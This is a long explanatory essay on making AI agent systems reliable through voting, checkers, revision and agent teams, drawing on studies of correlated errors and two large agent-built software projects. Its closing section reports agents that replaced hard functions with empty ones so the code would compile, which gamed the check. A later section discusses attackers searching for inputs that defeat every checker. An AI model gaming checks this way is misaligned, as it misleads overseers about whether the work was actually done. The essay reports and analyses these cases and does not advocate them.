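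In a preliminary sample, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But the sample covered only about 1 percent of the puzzle, so it would probably have missed a problem that affected only a handful of steps. The chance of solving the whole puzzle can be no higher than the chance of getting any one step right. If the model had a 40 percent chance of getting a particular step right and always made the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes would get that step right only 23 percent of the time, and a lead of eight only 4 percent.

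### What the puzzle leaves out

The run tested whether a system could follow instructions a million times in a row. Each agent received a complete strategy: if the last move was of the smallest disk, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it; otherwise, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the run as "flawless execution of a known plan". The agents didn't have to work out the steps, and the program could compare their answers character by character.

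A few lines of code can also solve the puzzle instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they used the puzzle to see how far a language model could get in a long task, not to find a solution. Because the answers were known, they could easily measure the model's error rate. They answer the objection that real work usually tolerates a few mistakes by arguing that a puzzle that allows none exposes kinds of error that other tests would miss.

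Both replies are reasonable defenses of the puzzle as a test, but neither shows that a lot of useful work can be broken up in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues call this the central open question. They expect planning to be harder than following a plan, because the number of steps isn't known in advance and two good ideas may be worded differently.

The researchers also tried one task in which the agents had to find the steps themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and combined them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers. Calculators already do this more reliably, and multiplication has a single right answer, so the experiment is only a small step towards less regular work.

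*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting "stochastic redundancy". Each vote is another random draw from the same model with the same information. Voting therefore removes random errors but can't add information the model lacks.

### A puzzle with harder steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to a less regular puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two groups by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 168 with 12 pieces on each side. The prompt again included the best strategy, and the models couldn't use outside tools.

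With a separate call for each step and no voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 14 percent of puzzles with 11 pieces a side. Voting on each step until one answer led by three votes raised this to 76 percent. But with 12 pieces a side, the model solved only 16 percent even with voting, although that puzzle is 6,000 times shorter than the one MAKER solved.

On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini had an error rate of 8 percent or less on every step of the puzzles with up to 12 disks. On Checkers Jumping, it got most steps right nearly every time, but with 12 or more pieces per side it got some steps wrong more than half the time. On those steps, it usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical pieces when it wrote down the new position. When most samples contained the same miscount, extra votes made the wrong answer more likely to win, as Condorcet's condition predicts.

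Pushkin and Abbé found that context could help with these steps. They had GPT-5.2 plan eight moves ahead in a puzzle with 15 pieces a side. It got the hardest step right only half the time when its plan began at that step, but every time when the plan began two steps earlier. Their method, LEAD, accepts the next step if several samples all agree on it. If they disagree, LEAD adds context by having the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD then settles the disputed step by a vote among these plans, excluding any that contradict a move already made.

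With LEAD, o4-mini solved all the puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 56 percent of those with 12 and 76 percent of those with 13. It used about four to five times as many tokens as voting on isolated steps. LEAD looks ahead only when the samples disagree, so it can miss mistakes that the samples share. On the largest puzzles, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 agreed on the same mistake so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the samples to 70 per step.

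Breaking work into tiny pieces can therefore remove information that a model needs to avoid or notice a mistake. Pushkin and Abbé didn't run the full MAKER system, which also discards suspicious replies. They doubt this filter would have solved the problem, since a confident miscount may look normal. They also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which suggests a mixed group of models might vote better than copies of one.

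### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim for voting in ordinary business work. They work at Lyzr, a company that builds AI agents, and named their system after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system splits a task, such as checking an invoice, into small actions and gets five answers for each from models made by different companies. It groups answers with similar meanings and asks for up to 13 answers if the vote is close. Another model then picks the best answer from the largest group.

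They report that this reduces the error rate per action from 5 percent to 3.4 per million, a 14,700-fold improvement. But they state in their appendix that the defect rates follow directly from the binomial formula, the same one used for the table of majority votes above. The figure is therefore a prediction that assumes independent errors, not a count of mistakes in invoices or contracts.

The calculation has problems even if the errors are independent. With 13 voters and a 5 percent error rate, the formula gives about one defect per million, while 3.4 per million is the standard itself. The system also asks for more than five votes on only about 11 percent of actions, so most never get 13. At least four of the first five answers would be wrong on about 30 actions per million. If those wrong answers matched, the system would accept them without asking for more, and its defect rate would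 be higher than the standard allows.

The share of close votes also suggests that the errors aren't spread evenly. If every answer had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, at least two of the five would be wrong on 2.3 percent of actions, far fewer than the 11 percent that needed extra votes. Some actions are probably much harder or more ambiguous than others, or the system sometimes fails to group answers that mean the same thing.

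Patel and colleagues do consider what happens if errors are correlated. They give a bound on the error rate,

(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρp,

where p is the error rate of one answer and ρ is the correlation between errors. They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. With p at 5 percent, the bound is then about 0.4 percent, or 4,000 defects per million, however many models vote. They also state that their target can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but by their own bound a vote of 13 would need a correlation below about 0.00005.

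An error rate of 0.4 percent would still be more than ten times better than a single answer's, and worth having. Only a count of errors on real tasks would show whether the system achieves even that. Having a model pick the final answer also brings back von Neumann's problem with the last voter. If the grouping puts two similar but different invoice totals together, that model alone chooses between them.

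### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), proposed a similar use of voting in a 2016 blog post, *Reliability amplification*. He hoped to build a capable and trustworthy AI system by combining many decisions from a weaker one, then repeating the process with the result. But each round can multiply the failures. In his example, a weak system makes a bad decision 1 percent of the time, and a stronger one combines ten of its decisions. If one bad decision spoils the result, the stronger system fails about 10 percent of the time. After a few more rounds, it would almost always fail.

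Christiano therefore wanted a second procedure to lower the failure rate between rounds, and a majority vote among independent copies was the obvious candidate. How much voting helps depends on where it takes place. In his example, voting on three complete results would leave a failure rate of about 2.6 percent, still worse than the original 1 percent. Voting three ways on each of the ten decisions takes the same 30 calls and lowers the failure rate to about 0.3 percent. MAKER benefits from the same effect when it corrects errors before they can combine.

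He saw that a simple majority vote wouldn't be enough. It suits decisions with a few possible answers, but useful systems also have to write long messages and plans, and two good plans are seldom identical. Splitting a plan into small decisions makes voting possible, but each decision may lack the context needed for a good plan, as happened on a smaller scale in Checkers Jumping.

Voting also fails if some input makes every copy behave badly. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, security amplification, because an attacker could search for such inputs. Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps offer some protection, since people can restrict what each agent sees and does, and agents that run separately have less chance to collude. But all of MAKER's agents in the Hanoi run were copies of one model, so an input that reliably misled one would have misled the rest.

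## Errors that copies and checkers share

Retries, votes and repeated checks all rely on multiplying failure rates, which works only if one component is no more likely than usual to fail on tasks where another has failed. When components share errors, multiplying underestimates the failure rate, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

Backup equipment has the same problem. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Engineers often allow for such events with the common-cause or beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of a component's failures hits every copy at once, while the rest hit each copy independently. If each copy fails with probability q, and the system fails only when all n copies do, the system's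 failure probability is roughly

βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

Adding copies shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the result for components that fail 10 percent of the time.

| Copies | No failures shared | 0.1% of failures shared | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.01% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.51% |
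| Unlimited | 0 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

If each copy fails 10 percent of the time and 5 percent of those failures are shared by every copy, adding copies can't bring the system's failure rate below 0.5 percent. To reach 99.99 percent reliability, at most one failure in a thousand can be shared. A checker can likewise miss at most one failure in a thousand, because a failure it misses gets through just as a shared failure gets past the other copies.

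The model is crude because it assumes that a failure affects either every copy or just one. Real errors often affect several copies but not all.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output most versions agree on. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but its cost largely confined it to safety-critical systems. Language models have made code so cheap that people are experimenting with the method again. It assumes that separately written programs fail independently of one another.

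Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

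Six of the versions never failed, and the average success rate was 99.93 percent per test. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 we would expect if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when we would expect less than one such test in a million.

We can calculate from these counts how well voting would have done, averaged over every possible choice of versions. In the next table, a vote fails if most of the participating versions fail.

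| Versions voting | Failures per million tests | Failures per million if versions failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 3 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 27 | 0 | practically 0 |

A vote among three versions would have cut failures by a factor of 19, which could well justify building all three. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600. The last row also shows that the beta-factor model can be too pessimistic. At most eight versions failed on the same test, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time, though a million tests could easily miss an input on which 14 of them fail.

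About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not always with a computer's rounding. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson blamed common misunderstandings of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. The common faults they first analysed all involved versions from both universities, so a shared teacher can't explain them.

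The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little work experience, so Knight and Leveson warn against generalising from one application. But the version written by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

A model published a year earlier explains how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, give each input x a difficulty θ(x). This is the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on that input. If p is the average difficulty, a program chosen at random fails with probability p. Two programs chosen at random both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², so across all inputs they fail together with probability

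average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

The first term, p², is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so two separately written programs fail together with probability greater than p².

Shared errors can remove the benefit of voting. Suppose programs fail on 1 percent of inputs on average. If all inputs are equally hard, a vote among three programs fails on 0.03 percent of them. But suppose instead that half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 2 percent of inputs, and none fail on the rest. Programs still fail on 1 percent of inputs on average, but so does the vote, because it is wrong half the time on hard inputs. If more than half of the programs failed on each hard input, voting would make the system less reliable than a single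 program, as Condorcet's condition implies.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population, in which the same inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if developers have to use different methods. Suppose programs written by method A have difficulty θ_A on each input, programs written by method B have difficulty θ_B, and their average failure rates are p_A and p_B. One program of each kind will both fail with probability

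p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if method A fails half the time on 2 percent of inputs, and method B fails half the time on a different 2 percent, each fails on 1 percent overall but they never fail together. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that the same is possible for hardware, where operating conditions take the place of inputs.

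These results show that versions built with different methods could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent, but they don't identify any real methods that achieve this. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to assign methods in some systems that need only one working version. For votes in which two of three versions must be right, they found no simple rule without conditions that are impossible to verify in practice.

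Even versions that start out different can become more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the diversity between them. If developers debug all the versions against the same tests, the faults that remain will be ones those tests miss. Language models that different companies tune on the same benchmarks could likewise be left with the faults those benchmarks miss.

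### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
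| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Stronger models agreed more often when both were wrong. According to a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different developers would give the same wrong answer on about 60 percent of the questions they both got wrong. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, that figure would be about 74 percent. Having the same developer added only two percentage points.

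Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer appear to make the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, because wrong keys would account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

The 60 percent figure also isn't a beta factor, because it leaves out how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a system builder needs. It is the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one of the two is wrong.

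Shared errors also make models less reliable as judges. Kim and colleagues had the strongest model from each developer grade the others by comparing their answers with its own. A judge using this method marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake. As a result, each judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

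### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

Kohli measured how much the judges' errors overlapped using a formula from survey statistics. If a panel has k judges and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, its effective number of independent votes is

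k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

A panel of k judges is worth k independent votes if the judges are uncorrelated, and one vote if they are perfectly correlated. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72 percent of the pairs, about the same as its best member. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. A system that accepts a result whenever all the judges agree would therefore have barely one nine of reliability on this task.

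Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't share. But Kohli found similar results on a test with fixed correct answers, in which the judges compared two responses to a prompt. The panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent votes and was right 92.7 percent of the time, while the best single judge scored 95.5 percent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

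Kohli also estimates that ten human labels per pair would carry as much information as four to six independent votes. That comparison favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave.

### Questions that defeat every model

An effective number of votes depends on correlations between pairs of judges, so it can't show how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If all three are independent, they all fail on one question in eight. If the third fails only when exactly one of the others does, the three never fail together. If the third fails whenever both or neither of the others do, and only then, all three fail on one question in four.

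In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) directly counted the questions that every model got wrong. A system that chooses one of the models' answers will also get these questions wrong, however it chooses, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right.

| Test | Models | Questions all models got wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
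| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 94.8% |
| Hard programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 | 92.1% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 100% |

The counts are small, so the ceilings are rough. For mathematics, the 95 percent confidence interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3 to 8.1 percent. Some of those failures could also be grading mistakes, since Chen says automatic grading is sensitive to how the program extracts each answer. An earlier version misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points before Chen corrected it. Even so, the ceiling is far below 99.99 percent. Chen also predicted the joint failure rate in mathematics from the correlations between pairs of models, but got only 2.1 percent, less than half the measured rate.

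The perfect ceiling for science came from the multiple-choice format. With the options visible, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10. In a large pool, some model is likely to pick the right option by luck, which hides questions that none of them can answer. But models can still all fail on a multiple-choice question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same wrong answer out of nine.

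Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to a system that can write a new answer after seeing the others, or that gets help from outside the pool. It also matters less if the system can recognise the hard questions and hand them to a person.

### Chains of checks

Shared errors also limit how much we gain from checking a result repeatedly. The odds rule multiplies the odds by the same factor for each check a result passes, which assumes that all wrong results are equally easy to catch. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, drops this assumption. Each wrong result has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. If the checks never reject a correct result, and a share p of results are correct before checking, the share of accepted results that are correct is

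p / [p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ].

The first check catches the easy errors. The wrong results that survive are mostly ones the checker tends to accept, so each later check catches a smaller share of those that remain. In Han's example, half of the results are initially correct, a wrong result passes a single check 30 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong result is 0.3.

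| Checks passed | Correct, if the checks are independent | Correct, with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check works equally well whether the checks are correlated or independent, so a system builder who tests only that one won't notice the correlation. Reaching 99.99 percent would take about 270 correlated checks by Han's formula, compared with eight independent ones.

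Some errors may pass every check. If these blind spots make up a share s of the wrong results, accuracy can't exceed

p / [p + (1 − p)s].

If 90 percent of results are initially correct and 5 percent of the wrong ones fall in a blind spot, the ceiling is 99.4 percent. For a ceiling of 99.99 percent, the blind spot can contain no more than about one in every 1,100 wrong results, which is close to the one in a thousand that the beta-factor model allows.

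Adding checks can lower accuracy if the checks sometimes reject correct results. In another of Han's examples, accuracy peaks at 78.7 percent after five checks, then falls to 62 percent after 20. Some wrong results pass nearly every check but few correct ones do, so a long series of checks removes correct results faster than wrong ones.

Han tested the theory only on simulated data and knows of no measurement of this correlation for a real model and its checker. To measure it, Han proposes collecting a model's own wrong results and running the checker on each at least twice. Two runs are enough to estimate the correlation, but finding blind spots takes many more. In Han's simulation, five runs could hardly distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97 percent of the time, but 50 runs could.

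### Making errors less alike

Using a different model is the easiest change. For six models of similar accuracy, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models, compared with 0.80 between repeated answers from the best single model. When the models were equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. But when strong and weak models were mixed, the vote was usually less accurate than the group's best model. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, it was 10 points less accurate on average on a hard test.

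Using models from different companies may do little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 1.9. These experiments used existing models, so they don't show how much developers could gain by training models on deliberately different data.

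Giving the components different information can help more than changing the model. If three agents read the same outdated price list, they will agree on the wrong price, however differently they were trained. An agent that asks the supplier might catch the mistake. Extra context also fixed mistakes in Checkers Jumping that more votes on the same prompt had reinforced.

Han recommends replacing checkers of the same family entirely, for example with tools or other outside evidence. A model that reads a program may be convinced by the same faulty reasoning as the model that wrote it, but running the program shows what it does. Someone can check a claim about the physical world by counting the stock or measuring the part. In the beta-factor example, where shared failures hold the system at 99.5 percent reliability, a new kind of check would have to catch 98 percent of those failures to raise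 that to 99.99 percent.

Even a different kind of check can inherit an error. If a model misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still do the wrong thing. N-version programs have the same weakness when they share a specification. Knight and Leveson describe one project that avoided this by having two specifications written independently and comparing them before programming began. They also point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways in which several parts could fail together and changing the design to prevent them.

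### When someone is looking for the shared failure

The failure rates so far are averages over a particular mix of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed mix. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary customer requests, but an attacker chooses which inputs to send.

Suppose a model and all its checkers fail together on one input in a billion. On ordinary inputs, this system has nine nines of reliability. But someone who finds one of the bad inputs can send it repeatedly, and the system will fail every time. If the attacker can experiment on a copy of the system, even a very rare failure may be easy to find, because they can use near misses to guide the search instead of trying inputs at random.

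The average failure rate gives almost no information about how the system will do under attack. That depends on how hard it is to find an input that defeats every part at once. Adding a different kind of check makes such an input harder to find, especially if the check relies on something the attacker can't influence. For example, a forged invoice may fool every model that reads it, but it can't change the warehouse's count of what arrived.

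## Revision and collaboration on long projects

Retrying discards a failed attempt and starts again, which is too wasteful for a large project. A programmer who finds a bug in a million lines of code changes a few of them and keeps the rest. Each round of revision starts from the result of the last one and can repair some parts of the project while damaging others.

### Repair and damage

Suppose a project has many parts, and each round of revision repairs a wrong part with chance f and breaks a right one with chance b. If a share x of the parts are right before a round, the share that are right afterwards is

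x(1 − b) + (1 − x)f.

The share settles where repairs and damage balance, at

f / (f + b).

If each round of revision fixes 80 percent of the wrong parts (f = 0.8) and breaks 5 percent of the right ones (b = 0.05), the share of right parts settles at about 94 percent. A project that starts with 60 percent of its parts right reaches 89 percent after one round, 93 percent after two and 94 percent after three. After that, the number of wrong parts stays about the same, though which parts are wrong keeps changing. Revision makes a project worse if it starts above 94 percent. One round would take it from 98 percent to about 95.

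At the ceiling, the odds that a part is right are f to b, or 16 to 1 in this example. Reducing the damage raises the ceiling much more than improving the repairs does, because f can't exceed 1 and even perfect repairs would lift the ceiling only to 95 percent.

| Chance of breaking a right part, per round | Ceiling if a round repairs 80% of wrong parts | Ceiling if it repairs 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.1% | 88.9% |
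| 1% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.88% | 99.75% |
| 0.008% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

Programmers have two standard tools for lowering b. Regression tests check that what worked before a change still works, and version control stores every earlier version, so programmers can undo a change that fails the tests. If the tests catch 98 percent of broken parts, b falls from 5 to 0.1 percent and the ceiling rises to about 99.9 percent. To reach 99.99 percent, the tests can miss no more than one broken part in 625. Undoing a change also discards any repairs it contained, so it helps to keep changes small.

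These figures are per part. As with the steps of a long task, the chance that all the parts are right is lower.

In the model, every part is at risk in every round, which is too pessimistic for an agent that edits only the parts that are wrong. Suppose each edit succeeds with probability f but breaks m other parts on average. Each round then multiplies the number of wrong parts by 1 − f + m. If f is 0.8 and m is 0.5, errors fall by 30 percent a round and eventually disappear. If m is 1 instead, they grow by 20 percent a round. As a project gets larger and its parts depend more on one another, m may rise until revision stops helping.

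Averages also hide the parts that an agent can't repair however many rounds it gets. To repair a part, the agent has to notice that the part is wrong and know how to fix it.

### Self-correction

Early language models were bad at noticing their own mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes performed worse after trying.

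Under the repair-and-damage model, reviewing answers can make them less accurate overall. Suppose an AI's first answers are right 80 percent of the time. When it reviews them, it corrects 20 percent of the wrong answers but changes 10 percent of the right ones to wrong ones. Its success rate falls to 76 percent, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. A reviewer has to be more selective about what it changes when the first draft is more accurate.

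Those models are long out of date, but later models had the same problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) refers to a "self-correction blind spot" in language models. More recent agents catch some of their own mistakes, particularly when they can run an experiment. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe two research projects carried out by Claude Opus 4.8. In one, a result seemed to reverse the agent's main finding until the agent spot-checked the statistics and found an error. In the other, the agent compared its method with a rival one and had to abandon the main claim of its paper.

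Feedback from a test or experiment gives the model information it didn't have when it wrote the draft. A failed test shows that something is wrong and often roughly where, which raises f. It also gives the model less reason to change parts that work, which lowers b. The algebra program that interrupted models at a faulty equation helped in the same way.

### Teams of agents

Giving a draft to a different agent is another way to get a fresh look at it. Teams can also divide up a project that is too large for one agent, but they create new opportunities for error.

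*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examined records of agent teams at work and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. The study covered five open-source systems and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Patel and colleagues report that the collection later grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42 percent of the failures concerned the specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role. It attributes 37 percent to misalignment between agents and 21 percent to failures to verify the work properly.

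The middle figure probably overstates the harm from working together. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) counts withholding information and ignoring another agent's input as misalignment, and these failures can only happen in a team. But it also counts drifting from the task and acting against one's own stated reasoning, which a single agent can do.

Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better coordination, but found these weren't enough. They also concluded that better models wouldn't fix everything, since even a group of capable individuals can fail badly if it is poorly organised.

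The teams described above shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at teams in which each agent keeps its own private information. Some failures disappear, such as losing the shared conversation history, but others get worse, such as not asking for clarification. New failures also appear, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

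Collaboration can remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, agents worked in sequence, and later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) measures how such errors spread. The experimenters planted a small error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents had adopted it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the error passed from one to the next. In the paper's model, an agent becomes more likely to adopt an error as more of its neighbours do. Above a certain level of contact, a single error can spread through most of the team.

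### How organisation affects errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, all with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked independently and merged their results at the end. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. Agents in decentralised teams exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and direct messages between agents.

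The effect of adding agents depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate pieces, centralised teams did 80.8 percent better than a single agent in relative terms (for example, a rise from 40 to 72 percent). On a planning task where each step depended on the ones before it, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. The agents had to divide a fixed budget among themselves and compress what they knew into messages.

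Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's success rate exceeded about 45 percent. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to use teams to make a good agent extremely reliable. But the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, and the fixed budget kept teams from doing more work than a single agent, which might be their main advantage.

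Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent teams multiplied errors by 17.2, while centralised teams multiplied them by 4.4. These factors measure errors in the record of the agents' work, not failed tasks.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple model of the difference. In it, n agents each do one piece of a task and get it wrong with probability p. If any wrong piece ruins the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times p. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times p. A coordinator that caught about three errors in four would account for the gap between 17.2 and 4.4. The model can explain a factor of 17.2 only if the team has at least 18 agents, so agents in smaller teams must be creating errors in some other way, perhaps by misleading one another.

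Catching three errors in four is useful, but turning a 90 percent reliable component into a 99.99 percent reliable system requires catching 999 in 1,000. Using stronger models may not raise the catch rate enough. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that groups of large models reach almost total agreement and correct very few errors, whereas small models stay more independent. It suggests that larger models defer to one another because they give more persuasive reasons. Agreement does no harm when the group is right, but a team of persuasive agents needs some check that persuasive arguments can't influence.

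### Two large builds

In software, a test suite can be that check. Two projects from 2026 show how much agents can build when they have good tests. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Both men work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and each is reporting on his own project.

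| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 |
| Size | 100,000 lines of new code | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Computing cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Human role | One researcher designed the tests and the agents' working environment | One engineer planned the port, monitored the agents and changed their instructions |
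| Existing checks | Compiler test suites and GCC, an established compiler | Bun's test suite, with over a million assertions, and the original program |
| Known defects | Fails about 1% of tests in most suites, can't build every project, produces slow code | 19 regressions, all since fixed |

Carlini ran each agent in a loop, without a coordinator. Each agent chose a problem, wrote a note so that no other agent would take the same one, worked on the problem and merged the result into the shared code. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong.

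This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. But when they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug.

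Near the end of the project, Carlini reports, "new features and bugfixes frequently broke existing functionality". He introduced stricter automatic testing of every change, which is the standard way to lower b, but it didn't remove the problem entirely. He tried hard to fix several remaining defects, but thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. We would expect such a limit when the agents introduce defects about as fast as they fix them.

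The compiler can build Linux for three families of processors, but it still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on x86 processors, the kind found in most PCs. Its output runs more slowly than the code GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Lattner concluded that AI automates implementation and so makes design and stewardship more important. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves, because it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done.

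The Bun port was larger but also better specified. The agents could compare each new file with the original, and the test suite worked for both versions because it was in a third language. For every agent writing code, at least two others looked for bugs. These reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner thought an agent reviewing its own code would be too inclined to approve it. In one case, the reviewers found code that looked plausible and compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

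The reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have shared some of its blind spots, as identical voters do. Sumner doesn't report how many bugs they missed. He also had to correct the process several times, each time by changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Agents in a shared workspace ran commands that interfered with one another's work. When he told them to make all the code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones, a mild form of gaming the check.

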